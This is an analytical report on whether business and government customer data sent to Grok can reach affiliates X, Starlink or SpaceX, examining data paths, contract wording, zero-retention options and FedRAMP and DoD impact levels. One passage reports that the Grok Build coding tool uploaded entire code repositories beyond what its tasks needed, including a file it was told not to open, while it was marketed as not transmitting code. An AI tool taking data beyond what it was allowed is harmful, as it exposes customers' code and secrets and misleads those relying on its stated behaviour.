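# Keeping customer data apart when an AI developer and consumer platforms have the same owner

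## What has to be kept apart, and why does common ownership make it harder?

Several developers of leading AI models belong to corporate groups that also run social networks, advertising businesses or internet services. Businesses and governments enter contracts, source code and case files into these models, and the developers promise that their sister companies will not get any of it. This promise relies on data isolation, which means that nobody, including the provider's affiliates, reads, copies or uses one customer's data outside the service that received it. Affiliates are companies that control the provider, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

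Suppose a procurement officer at a US federal agency pastes a draft contract into Grok and asks for a clearer version. The draft contains a price ceiling, the names of two possible suppliers and the agency's reasons for preferring one of them. SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI, makes Grok. Its parent, SpaceX, also owns the social network X and runs the satellite internet service Starlink. If the contract is for launches or satellite links, SpaceX may well want to bid on it.

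Although the officer is invented, Carahsoft, a company that resells software to government, does carry xAI's business agreement in its files for the General Services Administration's purchasing schedule. In 2025 xAI was also a late addition to a list of firms contending for up to $200 million in federal contracts, according to an NBC News report that the advocacy group Free Press cites in *X / SpaceX*.

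Customer data here means the draft and the answer that Grok returns. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers groups the two as "User Content" and excludes "system metadata and logs" from that definition. Those logs record who used the service, when, from which device and how much. A promise about User Content does not automatically cover them.

Customers do not always know what they have sent, either. In July 2026 a security researcher reported that Grok Build, the company's coding tool, was uploading much more of customers' code repositories than its tasks required. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop soon afterwards without users installing an update, so the company had probably changed something on its own servers. It then deleted the data. The complaint was about over-collection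 by one company, not about X or Starlink, but it is relevant to isolation because the provider can change how much data it collects without the customer doing anything.

### How the companies came under one parent

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a registration document for its June 2026 public share sale, X's parent company became part of xAI on March 28, 2025, and xAI became part of SpaceX on February 2, 2026. Customer contracts took longer to change. Under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), business customers were still contracting with X.AI LLC in May 2026. The consumer terms named SpaceXAI LLC on October 12, and by October 27 both consumers and businesses were contracting with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

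xAI had earlier described itself to users differently. xAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) stated that "xAI is a separate company from X Corp", which runs X. The same sentence appeared in xAI's *Terms of Service* of June 2025, some months after xAI had taken over X's parent. The company's description of itself in the October 2026 consumer terms omits it.

X and xAI were separate legal entities before they merged, but that did not necessarily keep their customer data apart. SpaceX's filing treats both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", and SpaceX therefore restated its past accounts to include the other two businesses. By that account, X and xAI had the same controller before they merged, which made them affiliates. xAI (2023) had already reserved the right to disclose personal information to affiliates, defined by common control.

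Four other groups have a similar shape.

| Group | AI models | Consumer platforms | Business or government offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok | X, Starlink | Grok Business, the Grok API, a government version |
| Google | Gemini | Search, YouTube, Gmail | Google Cloud, Workspace, Gemini for Government |
| Meta | Llama | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Llama models that customers can run themselves |
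| Microsoft | Its own MAI models, and OpenAI's under licence | LinkedIn, Bing, Xbox | Azure, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Government |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin, TikTok, CapCut | Volcano Engine, a cloud service |

The resemblance has limits. A customer who runs Llama on its own machines doesn't have to send prompts to Meta, so isolation is hardly an issue. Microsoft and Google have sold business software alongside their consumer products for many years, giving customers time to find the weak points, whereas SpaceX assembled its group in a little over ten months.

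### Five data paths

A data path is a route by which customer data could reach an affiliate. There are five such paths, and the procurement officer's draft could in principle travel along any of them.

The most discussed is training, in which the provider adds customers' prompts to the material from which it builds or adjusts a model. Training changes the model's internal numbers so that it predicts such text better, and a model can sometimes reproduce a distinctive passage from its training data almost word for word. If the draft is used in training and X then uses the resulting model, the price ceiling has moved to X's side of the group, even though nobody copied a file. The arrangement is realistic, since X says on its Grok help page that some of its own features, including recommendations, run on the model.

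Staff access is more direct, because support agents, engineers and abuse investigators sometimes have to open conversations to do their work. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers allow "authorized personnel" to review content to improve features, investigate misuse or meet legal duties. An investigator tracing one abusive account across Grok and X might work with a colleague at X and open the draft along the way, with a plausible business reason for each step.

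Usage records and de-identified data also have to be kept apart. The officer's usage records would not contain the text of the draft, but they could show that one procurement office used Grok heavily in the fortnight before an award. De-identified data is data from which the provider has removed whatever points to a particular person or customer. In its 2024 policy, xAI reserved the right to share "anonymized, aggregated and de-identified usage data" with related companies. Starlink's November 2025 policy went further. *Starlink globalizes its policies and adds specificities for Nigeria and South Korea* (Duong, 2025) records that Starlink may use de-identified data from and about its users for "any purpose" the law permits. De-identification protects individuals better than institutions. Removing the officer's name does little to hide the agency if only one agency is buying satellites that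 month, although pooling the records of thousands of customers would hide it well enough.

The fourth path is a search that the model sends to an affiliate's platform. Grok can decide to search X while answering a question, and SpaceXSI's *X Search* documents the same ability for developers. If the officer asks whether a supplier in the draft is reliable, the model may send X a query containing the supplier's name. X's privacy policy, as reproduced in TermsHub's *查看政策在不同版本之间的内容变化* (2026), lists search terms among the log information that X collects. One name reveals little, but a week of queries from one office might reveal its shortlist. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the search tool is working as intended.

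Finally, sister companies may share systems and administrators, such as a login system, a storage cluster or an on-call engineering team. An administrator with rights over the shared layer can read what both companies keep there, and one mistaken permission can expose it. SpaceX mentions "infrastructure-sharing arrangements" among its integration steps, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. This general phrase is evidence that sharing is under way in the group, but not that Grok's business data sits on the same machines as X's.

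A clause that forbids training closes the first path and leaves the other four where they were.

### What a common owner changes

Most of these risks exist without any affiliate, because every cloud provider has staff, logs and administrators. Common ownership can make it easier to move data from one company to another. Unrelated companies have to propose a deal, agree on a price and sign a contract, and each side has lawyers who worry about its own liability. Inside a group, a decision by the person at the top can replace all of that.

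At SpaceX that person is Elon Musk, who is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and holds shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX told investors that he would be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of the board, and that it intended to use Nasdaq's exemptions from some governance rules for "controlled" companies. If he wanted X and SpaceXSI to pool a dataset, a customer could not count on other shareholders to stop him, though regulators, contracts or the engineers who would have to build the connection might.

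Legal pressure on one company can fall on another because they have the same owner. After Musk refused to obey court orders to suspend accounts on X, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink. The government eventually seized $3.3 million from the two companies, as Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. X was not yet part of SpaceX at the time. The case concerned money, not data, but a court or government that wanted data from the group could try the same tactic.

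Rules on sharing data with outsiders also tend not to cover affiliates. Companies usually promise not to give data to "third parties", but a sister company may not count as one, or may fall under an exception. In its 2024 policy, xAI said it did not share personal information with third parties, but listed its "related companies" among the exceptions, for customer support, technical operations and other purposes. X's policy has one sentence on sharing with affiliates, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026): "We may share information amongst our affiliates to provide our products and services." X describes an opt-out for sharing with outside "collaborators", but the sentence on affiliates doesn't include one.

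Statutory definitions can have the same effect. In its *CCPA Transparency Report*, which covers requests under the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2025, SpaceXSI states that it does not "sell" personal information and did not "share" it that year, as the act defines those words. The act defines "sharing" as disclosure to a third party for a certain kind of targeted advertising, and it can treat companies under common control and common branding as one business. A customer may therefore learn little from the statement about transfers inside the group, even if it is accurate.

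Real separation also costs money, because it requires a second set of servers, a second login system, a second on-call team, and engineers who aren't allowed to reuse tools their colleagues have already built. Two unrelated companies pay for this duplication anyway. In a merged group it looks like waste, and managers who have just promised investors the benefits of a merger have a reason to remove it. A series of sensible savings can weaken the separation without anybody deciding to look at customers' data.

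The data is also worth money. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, reported that SpaceX had discussed buying the customer records of defunct startups to train Grok, so it presumably sees some value in the records of active businesses too. In a filing that Social Media Today summarised, SpaceX also told investors that Grok's "continuous, proprietary access to real-time data inflows" from X, about 350 million posts a day, was an advantage over competitors.

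Most of the data transfers these companies have described run towards the model, with posts going from X to Grok and profiles from X to SpaceXSI. The procurement officer fears transfers in the other direction, from Grok to X or to the part of SpaceX that bids for contracts. The public documents contain much less evidence of these, though they allow for them. X states in its policy that it may receive information about users from its corporate affiliates.

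There is a serious case that the worry is overdone. Large groups have run separate business services for years and have a strong reason to keep them separate, because a company that sells cloud software to banks and hospitals would lose those customers if it fed their files to its advertising arm. Google, the best example, earns most of its money from advertising. For years it scanned consumer Gmail messages to choose advertisements but kept the paid business version out of that system. In 2017, under commercial pressure, it announced that it would stop this scanning and bring consumer Gmail into line with the business product.

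The argument is good as far as it goes, but customers can only punish what they find out about, and four of the five data paths leave little trace that a customer could see. The incentive also grows with the size of the business at stake. Google had millions of paying organisations to lose in 2017. SpaceXSI is still trying to win its own, and the title of a Forrester analyst's post, *Will Enterprises Ever Choose SpaceX’s Grok And Cursor?*, suggests how far it has to go. A buyer can't tell from the incentive alone whether a newcomer will guard its reputation more closely for that reason or decide that training data is worth more to it than a small enterprise business.

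### In consumer products, sharing is the default

Outside the business tiers, the companies themselves describe the sharing. X may give its AI affiliate users' public posts, profile details and conversations with Grok on X, for training and personalisation. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* described how X had quietly turned on the training setting by default. The setting was still on by default for US users in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). At that time, X was asking the Federal Trade Commission to end the 2022 order that constrains its handling of user data.

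Users can switch the setting off, but if they rate a Grok answer with a thumbs up or down, that conversation may still be used for training. X also says that the opt-out does not prevent a deployed model from learning through its "normal use" in X features.

More data can also now pass from X to Grok's developer. In 2024, a person who signed in to Grok with an X account gave xAI five items: their username, display name, numeric ID, profile picture URL, and whether they paid for X Premium. Under the October 2026 consumer terms, SpaceXSI may import the user's date of birth, location, preferences, usage data, past conversations with Grok on X, and post history, including posts to and from protected accounts that the user can view. The import may therefore include other people's private posts.

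Starlink followed in January 2026. Reuters' *Musk's Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* compared the new policy with an archived version from November and found that the language on AI was new. Unless users opt out, Starlink may use their data to train AI models and may share it with "third-party collaborators". Starlink collects location, payment details, internet addresses and what it calls communication data, which includes audio and visual information and the contents of shared files. The policy left unclear which of these would be used for training, so it does not show that Starlink trains models on its subscribers' internet traffic. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in such documents, also found that Starlink had removed its statement that it did not knowingly sell user information (Duong, 2026, *Starlink allows third-party collaborators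 to use personal information globally*). The new policy came less than three weeks before SpaceX completed its takeover of xAI.

Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. A chat about hiking could lead to advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not target advertisements using conversations about health, religion, political views and some other sensitive subjects, and it left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the initial rollout. Elsewhere, people who disliked the change had little choice but to stop talking to the assistant.

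Business and government tiers are exceptions to this pattern. SpaceXSI promises in its business terms, with some qualifications, not to train on User Content, and the 2024 privacy policy did not apply to business customers' data. But the exception depends on the account used, and there are several ways to reach Grok. If the procurement officer opens Grok inside X, X's terms apply, and X advises against entering confidential information there. If the officer uses the public Grok site without logging in, SpaceXSI gets full rights, where the law permits, to use the draft for product development and training. The business terms apply only if the officer uses the agency's own subscription. An account that the officer creates with a work email address may end up linked to that subscription, if the agency has one.

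## What do the contracts promise about affiliates?

Business customers of Grok get a contract in place of the consumer terms. Large customers can negotiate their own, and everyone else gets the standard one. Its main part is SpaceXSI's enterprise terms of October 27, 2026. SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) covers personal data and prevails where the two conflict. Together they limit fairly tightly what SpaceXSI may do with a customer's content, but they are much vaguer about which companies in the group may hold it.

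### Training, deletion and de-identified data

SpaceXSI promises not to use User Content to train AI systems or to develop new products or features, "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings". The terms don't define these disclosures or settings.

According to *Security*, a page of SpaceXSI's developer documentation, people who use Grok Build see a screen asking them to let the company keep their data to improve the product and the model. SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* says the company sometimes offers free credits to customers who agree to training on their business data. Both are optional, but the person who clicks through the screen may be an engineer with no authority to give away the employer's source code.

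"Disclosures to Customer" is harder to interpret. It may only refer to the notices that come with such settings, or it may let SpaceXSI create an exception by announcing one. The documentation supports the first reading. It says that SpaceXSI never trains on inputs or outputs from the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls the model, without explicit permission. But the enterprise terms state that they are the complete agreement between the parties, so a court might give a help page little weight. US courts often resolve an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, but the terms exclude that rule.

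In the version of May 12, 2026, when SpaceXSI was still xAI, the training ban had no qualifications, but it did not cover product development. The current promise is broader, but the new rider adds an exception to it.

The promise covers only User Content, which means what passes through "the Services". In October SpaceXSI excluded from that phrase any data that a customer sends solely for support and anything sent to a beta feature. Beta features "are not part of the Services" and may have their own terms, whereas in May they were still test features within the services. If the procurement officer tries an experimental feature on the draft contract, or pastes the draft into a support ticket to show what went wrong, the training ban and the deletion deadline may not apply to it. The confidentiality clause should still protect the support ticket, because it covers anything the recipient ought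 to recognise as confidential.

SpaceXSI agrees to delete User Content within 30 days of the end of a session. It may keep content longer if the law requires it, or if this is "reasonably necessary" for safety, security, moderation or investigating misuse. It must then keep only the minimum and delete it once the reason no longer applies. SpaceXSI decides when that happens, and it has no duty to tell the customer that a draft has triggered a filter. Outside these exceptions, the May terms allowed a longer period only if an order form provided for it. Since October, a line in the documentation or a "conspicuous" notice in the product is enough.

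De-identified data has the fewest limits on use. SpaceXSI may derive it from a customer's use of Grok, owns the result, and may use it for any lawful purpose. The October terms require that the anonymisation be irreversible and that the data not reveal any User Content or confidential information. This improves on the May terms, which set no such conditions. As written, the conditions should prevent the company from passing on statistics that reveal an agency's shortlist. But nothing restricts who in the group may receive the data, and customers can't check whether the conditions are met because they never see the dataset.

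The training ban and the 30-day rule do not apply to raw usage records, which are not User Content. The addendum covers only personal data that a customer supplies as User Content.

### Could X receive the content?

Neither document mentions X. The *Enterprise FAQs* still include xAI's old statement that SpaceXSI is separate from X Corp., but that statement does not specify what the two companies may share.

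The contracts' promises about affiliates depend mostly on how they define the "Receiving Party", which has to protect the customer's confidential information, including all User Content. The definition is "the other Party or its Affiliates", and the words "or its Affiliates" can be read in two opposite ways.

On the wide reading, SpaceXSI and X together are the recipient, so moving the officer's draft from one to the other is not a disclosure. X's employees count as the recipient's employees and may see the draft if they need to know what is in it.

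On the narrow reading, the words require X to protect anything it is given but don't give it a right to receive anything. Lawyers often add affiliates to such a definition so that a company cannot escape its obligations by having a subsidiary receive the documents. The list of people with whom the recipient may share information supports this reading, because it includes employees, directors, contractors, advisers and even genuine potential acquirers and investors, but not affiliates. SpaceXSI's list did include affiliates in May. A customer's lawyer would argue that SpaceXSI removed them to withdraw the permission. SpaceXSI's lawyer could reply that the drafters had moved affiliates into the definition, which made the entry in the list unnecessary.

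Even on the wide reading, X could not do what it liked with the draft, because the customer licenses SpaceXSI to use its content only as reasonably necessary to provide the service, to deal with fraud, security risks, abuse and breaches of the agreement, and to run safety or compliance operations. This limit is the strongest protection in the contract. None of the permitted purposes covers choosing advertisements, improving X's recommendations or preparing SpaceX's bid for a launch contract. If a SpaceX bid manager read the officer's price ceiling, SpaceXSI would be in breach whichever reading a court preferred.

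The licence is unclear about safety work. It does not limit "abuse" to abuse of Grok, or "safety or compliance operations" to SpaceXSI's own. If the group ran a single investigations team for Grok and X to save money, a broad reading of these terms would let X staff on that team open a business customer's conversations while tracing a suspicious account. The customer would then be relying on those staff not to use what they had read for anything else.

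The addendum raises the same question in different words. SpaceXSI agrees not to combine personal data covered by US privacy laws with personal data from "any third party", except as necessary to provide the service, but it is unclear whether X is a third party. The addendum also uses the term to define a subprocessor, an outside company that SpaceXSI engages to process personal data. SpaceXSI has to publish a list of subprocessors and give 15 days' notice before adding one. If X is a third party, the first rule covers X's data, and SpaceXSI must list X before X processes any of the customer's personal data. Otherwise the customer has neither protection. SpaceXSI can hardly treat X as a third party in one clause but not the other, so finding any sister company on the list would suggest that SpaceXSI regards affiliates as third parties.

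SpaceXSI's ban on combining data has another gap. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) bars the company from combining a business customer's personal data with data from third parties or with what it collects "from OpenAI's own interactions with individuals", which would include its consumer accounts. SpaceXSI's version omits the restriction on data from the company's own interactions, although the company may import consumers' data from X. The purpose limits should still prevent SpaceXSI from combining business customers' data with consumers' data, but the clause on combining data does not clearly do so.

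A transfer could also happen without any dispute about definitions, because SpaceXSI may assign the whole agreement to an affiliate without the customer's consent. If it chose X or SpaceX, that affiliate would become the contracting company and take on the same duties. Such clauses are common, and mergers would be awkward without them, but this group's contracting company changed twice in 2026.

Affiliates also gained protections in October. They may rely on the limits on liability, the choice of Texas courts and the waiver of jury trials and class actions, even though they have not signed anything. No sentence in the terms lets a customer enforce the confidentiality clause against them. A customer who sued X would probably argue that X, as part of the "Receiving Party", had also accepted the duty of confidentiality, and X could answer that it had never agreed to the terms.

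A clause barring SpaceXSI from giving User Content to any affiliate without the customer's written consent would settle most of this. The terms allow changes that both sides sign, so a buyer with some bargaining power can ask for one.

### Personal data and zero data retention

SpaceXSI sets a stricter rule for personal data, and many customers have probably broken it without noticing. Under the addendum, customers may send personal data only through an API with zero data retention (ZDR) switched on, which means the provider deletes prompts and answers upon delivering the response or very soon after. Personal data has its usual broad legal meaning, so the name of a supplier's sales manager in a draft contract would count. Grok's ordinary business chat is not a ZDR service.

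With ZDR on, SpaceXSI promises to delete content when it delivers the response or one hour after processing, whichever comes first, and to keep no logs, backups or copies for any purpose, "including safety, debugging, or legal compliance". If a court later demands the conversation, SpaceXSI will have nothing to hand over, so customers who need a record will need to keep their own.

An administrator can switch ZDR on in the account settings, but only for a whole team. According to SpaceXSI's documentation, the team then loses stored conversations, file uploads, searchable document collections and cheaper batch processing, and has to delete any existing files and collections first. Every response includes a header, a short machine-readable label that shows whether ZDR is active. Customers can use it to catch their own configuration mistakes, but not to check what happens on SpaceXSI's servers.

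On the same page, the company advises most customers not to enable ZDR because it disables some features. This advice suits customers who send no personal data, but few businesses can keep every name and email address out of their prompts. A customer who follows it and uses Grok normally will breach the addendum.

A customer that processes personal data outside the ZDR service breaches the contract, and SpaceXSI disclaims responsibility for that data. If the person whose data it is sues SpaceXSI, the customer has to defend it and cover its losses, and the liability cap does not apply to that obligation.

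### One personnel file, two services

A human resources manager at a manufacturing company might want a summary of an employee's file before a disciplinary meeting. The file contains the employee's name, address, salary and two written warnings.

She first uploads it to Grok Business chat. Doing so deliberately puts her employer in breach of the ban on personal data outside ZDR. SpaceXSI stores the file and the summary, encrypted, for up to 30 days after the session ends, or longer if an automated safety tool flags them. Those tools can read the conversation, as can authorised staff with a need to know, such as someone investigating misuse. Whether those staff could include people at X depends on which of the two readings of the confidentiality clause is correct. If Grok searches X for the employee's name, the query goes to X under either reading. SpaceXSI may also derive de-identified data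 from the exchange.

Suppose somebody at X is then found to have the file, and the employee sues both the employer and SpaceXSI. The employer would invoke the confidentiality clause, which covers the file like any other content. SpaceXSI would cite the addendum, which prevails in a conflict and under which SpaceXSI is not responsible for personal data sent outside ZDR. The employer could still ask a court to order X and SpaceXSI to stop using the file, but its claim for money would be weak, and it might have to pay SpaceXSI's costs of defending the employee's claim.

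Now suppose she uses the ZDR service. It isn't available from the chat window, so her company needs software that calls the API. Since ZDR blocks file uploads, the software has to put the text of the file in the prompt. SpaceXSI's machines hold the text while the model works on it, and SpaceXSI deletes it when it delivers the response, so staff have no stored conversation to open the next day. SpaceXSI also may not derive de-identified data from the exchange. Only a record that the account was used remains, without the content.

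The employer is now in a much better legal position, because it has kept to the contract and the confidentiality clause applies without the addendum's disclaimer. But it would have great difficulty discovering a failure, because nothing on its side would look different if SpaceXSI kept a copy by mistake. In the addendum, customers also acknowledge that SpaceXSI will hold no content under ZDR that would need auditing or notification. Deleting everything removes the risk that somebody reads the file later, but it also removes most of the evidence of who handled it.

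### How other providers word the same promises

A comparison shows which of these weaknesses are specific to SpaceXSI. The OpenAI entries on training, recipients and liability come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*. According to ConductAtlas, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, so a buyer should check the same clauses there. The Anthropic entries on those points come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. "Indirect loss" means knock-on harm such as a lost contract.

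| | SpaceXSI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer content | No, subject to disclosures and settings | No, unless the customer explicitly agrees | No |
| Affiliates among the permitted recipients | Unclear since October 2026 | Yes, if they need to know | Not listed |
| Indirect loss after a confidentiality breach | Excluded, except for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct | Recoverable | Excluded |
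| Cap of one year's fees on a confidentiality claim | Does not apply | Applies, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Applies |
| How a customer gets ZDR | Administrator switches it on, where available | OpenAI must approve it | Sales team must enable it |
| What the provider may still keep under ZDR | Nothing | Images flagged as possible child abuse material | Flagged conversations for up to two years, and data the law requires |

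OpenAI is the most open about affiliates, since it names them as recipients and binds them to the same need-to-know rule. This is less worrying than it would be at SpaceXSI because the main consumer business in OpenAI's group is its own ChatGPT, which the addendum addresses directly. Anthropic has the clearest wording, but its group has no social network, so its terms don't show how a company like SpaceX would operate under such simple language.

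Together, the two rows on money show that none of the three contracts offers full compensation for an ordinary, careless leak. SpaceXSI removes the cap on liability for confidentiality breaches but excludes the indirect losses that such breaches mostly cause. OpenAI's May 2025 terms let a customer claim for a lost deal, but only up to a year's fees. Anthropic's terms apply both limits.

SpaceXSI's promise of zero data retention (ZDR) is the most absolute, and the company may not be able to keep it fully. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child abuse material, and that OpenAI keeps flagged images for review even under ZDR. The same law presumably applies to SpaceXSI, but its clause has no such exception.

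The other developers have been moving towards more exceptions as their models grow more capable. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, that have a 30-day data retention requirement and that customers can't use under zero data retention (ZDR) without the company's express authorisation. Anthropic has since applied the same default to Fable 5.2, and gives safety monitoring as its reason. Axios reported that some enterprise customers already had ZDR agreements when Anthropic introduced the requirement. OpenAI makes customers apply for ZDR and accept additional requirements. It has said it wants to keep ZDR, and in August 2026 it previewed an automated system that looks for misuse across several conversations while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. A contract that promises zero retention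 may therefore not cover the model a customer most wants to use.

Google and Microsoft are structured more like SpaceX. Google Cloud's service terms bar Google from training or fine-tuning models on customer data without the customer's permission. Microsoft's data protection addendum suits the affiliate problem better because it bans whole categories of use, including advertising and user profiling, unless the customer has instructed otherwise. Such a ban depends much less on which company in the group uses the data.

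### Why a breach is hard to prove and to price

The Grok Build affair of July 2026 shows how a customer can catch a provider collecting more data than it claims to. A researcher who publishes as cereblab intercepted the tool's traffic. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in one test, on a 12-gigabyte code repository that the model never read, the tool exchanged about 192 kilobytes with the model and sent 5.1 gigabytes to company storage through a separate channel. From one captured upload, the researcher recovered a file that the tool had explicit instructions not to open. Until then, xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*.

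The researcher quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* used an ordinary consumer login, so the test did not establish a breach of the business terms. It did provide strong evidence of the upload, because the data was leaving a machine that the researcher controlled. If SpaceXSI passed the same files to X, they would move between the two companies' servers, where customers could not observe the transfer.

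Even in this case, customers could prove only that the company had collected their data. The company said it had never kept code from ZDR customers, but Axios noted that it remained unclear how long the company had stored the uploaded data, whether anyone had accessed it, and how customers could verify its deletion. Developers whose repositories contained passwords still had to consider changing them, since someone could have seen them before the data was deleted.

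The contract gives customers few ways to find out more. On request, SpaceXSI will supply documents that demonstrate its compliance, such as audit reports, but it may choose to send only a summary. It does not offer a general right to inspect its systems. OpenAI allows a customer to inspect or audit once a year, at the customer's expense and where data protection law requires it, but it too may substitute a summary if the law permits. SpaceXSI's European customers have somewhat stronger rights because the addendum incorporates the European Union's standard clauses for transfers abroad, which provide for audits that may include site visits.

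SpaceXSI might not have to tell customers if it shared their data with X. It promises notice of a security incident, where feasible within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, but the addendum defines an incident as a breach of security. A manager's decision to share data with X might breach the contract without being a breach of security. The confidentiality clause separately requires prompt notice of any "unauthorized disclosure". But if SpaceXSI's lawyers adopt the wide reading, passing content to X is not a disclosure, and the company could in good faith decide not to notify customers.

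A customer who suspects that X received its files can sue, and a lawsuit would give its lawyers access to internal records. But it would first need enough facts to get the case past the opening stage. It would have to sue in Wichita County, Texas, without a jury, and could not join other customers in a class action, so it would bear the whole cost of proving its claim. A claim expires two years and one day after the event or after the customer should have known of it, whichever is earlier. In practice, the time limit always runs from the event. As far as the law permits such a clause, a customer who learns in the third year that X received its files has no claim.

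Then the customer has to show how much it lost. Suppose a bidder in the SpaceX group learned that the officer's price ceiling was $40 million and bid $39 million. The agency might say that an uninformed bidder would have offered $34 million and claim the $5 million difference. But no document records the bid the company would otherwise have made, and the bidder can attribute its price to costs, risk or market conditions. SpaceXSI could also argue that the loss is indirect and therefore excluded. The exclusion would apply even more clearly to a private company that lost a contract to a better-informed competitor, because the terms list lost contracts and lost business opportunities among the losses it can't recover.

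Proof of wilful misconduct would lift the exclusion. Deliberate sharing for a bid ought to count as wilful misconduct, but sharing by an engineer who believed that X was part of the "Receiving Party" probably would not. The unclear definition of "Receiving Party" affects the remedy too, because people inside the group could honestly believe they were allowed to share.

A court order to stop is the more useful remedy, and the terms expressly let a customer seek one. It helps only if the customer discovers the breach and gets the order while the data still has value.

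### What federal buying adds

Federal agencies buy Grok under extra rules. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, telling agencies to permanently ban, in their AI contracts, the use of their non-public inputs and the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The requirement applies to solicitations from October 2025 onwards.

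This ban is firmer than SpaceXSI's own sentence, because a notice to the customer isn't explicit consent. But the memorandum binds agencies, and it applies to SpaceXSI only when a contracting officer puts the ban into a contract. Like any training ban, it doesn't cover the other four data paths, so other clauses have to cover them. A supplier could also argue that a model used only inside X, such as its recommendation system, isn't "publicly or commercially available" because X doesn't sell it.

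The low price of Grok could also limit what an agency recovers. Since September 2025, each agency has been able to buy 18 months of Grok for 42 cents under OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates discounts for the whole government. If an agency's order kept the commercial cap of one year's fees, a claim that SpaceXSI had deleted data too late would be worth at most 42 cents. The cap would not apply to a confidentiality claim, so it would be important for an agency to frame its complaint as one.

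An agency also has to establish which terms apply to it. The sections on permitted users and passwords in xAI's GSA schedule agreement are almost identical to those in the May 2026 commercial terms. If the confidentiality clause follows the same model, it still lists affiliates as permitted recipients, and the October terms on the company's website don't apply to the agency. Federal law generally bars agencies from promising open-ended payments that Congress hasn't funded, so the clause that makes customers cover SpaceXSI's losses should not bind them.

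In 2026 GSA also circulated a draft clause on AI systems that would put restrictions on training with government data directly into schedule contracts, so that agencies would not have to rely on each contracting officer to write the ban. An agency can't enforce a draft clause, so the procurement officer would need to check whether it appears in the agency's own order. Such a clause sets out SpaceXSI's obligations to the agency, but whether the company's systems actually keep the agency's draft document away from X is a technical question. For cloud services, the government checks this mainly through a separate security assessment called FedRAMP.

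## What do FedRAMP and the Defense Department's impact levels require?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. The Defense Department builds on FedRAMP's assessments but grades services on a separate scale, the Impact Levels (ILs). The two scales are easy to confuse, partly because FedRAMP used to call its own grades "impact levels" too. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the department's scale, warns in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) against describing a Defense grade as a FedRAMP one.

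### FedRAMP's baselines and classes

FedRAMP has long sorted services into three levels, Low, Moderate and High. Each level has a baseline, which is a list of required controls, or individual safeguards such as encrypting stored files. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. An agency picks a level based on how much harm would follow if the information leaked, changed or became unavailable. According to Vanta's *FedRAMP levels*, Low is for limited harm, Moderate for serious harm, and High for severe or catastrophic harm, which can include loss of life.

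Agencies usually treat material like the procurement officer's draft as Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), unclassified information that law or policy requires them to protect. Federal rules generally require at least Moderate protection for CUI, so a service at the Low level would not normally be enough.

In 2026 FedRAMP replaced these names with letters. Class B corresponds to Low, C to Moderate and D to High. Class A is a new entry level that a provider can reach with a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a common commercial audit of a company's security. FedRAMP (2026) makes its own independent assessment optional at that level. The letters apply to both FedRAMP routes. The older route, Rev5, still uses the lists of controls, each now one control shorter. The newer one, 20x, started in 2025 and relies much more on automated evidence. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications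 on June 11, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine treats FedRAMP's class letters as levels of security. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, disagrees. It says a higher class means more evidence that the safeguards work, and notes that FedRAMP itself has said a Class B system can be more secure than a Class D one. Schellman's description fits 20x, but under Rev5 a Class D provider must implement more than twice as many controls as a Class B one.

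### The Defense Department's levels

DISA's impact levels depend on the kind of information a service will hold. The numbering has gaps because DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4.

| Level | Information it admits | FedRAMP baseline it builds on | Who may share the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity information that is not CUI | Moderate | Anyone, including the public |
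| IL4 | CUI | Moderate, plus Defense controls | Mostly governments and their contractors |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified national security systems | High, plus Defense controls | Federal agencies and contractors working for them |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, plus controls for classified systems | The same, on a closed secret network |

The table follows DISA's January 2025 edition. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) dates the current release to December 2025, so a buyer should check the details against that release.

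A service that meets a level gets a provisional authorization from DISA. The authorization allows it into the department's catalogue, but an official in each Defense office that wants to use the service must still accept the risk.

### How a service gets through

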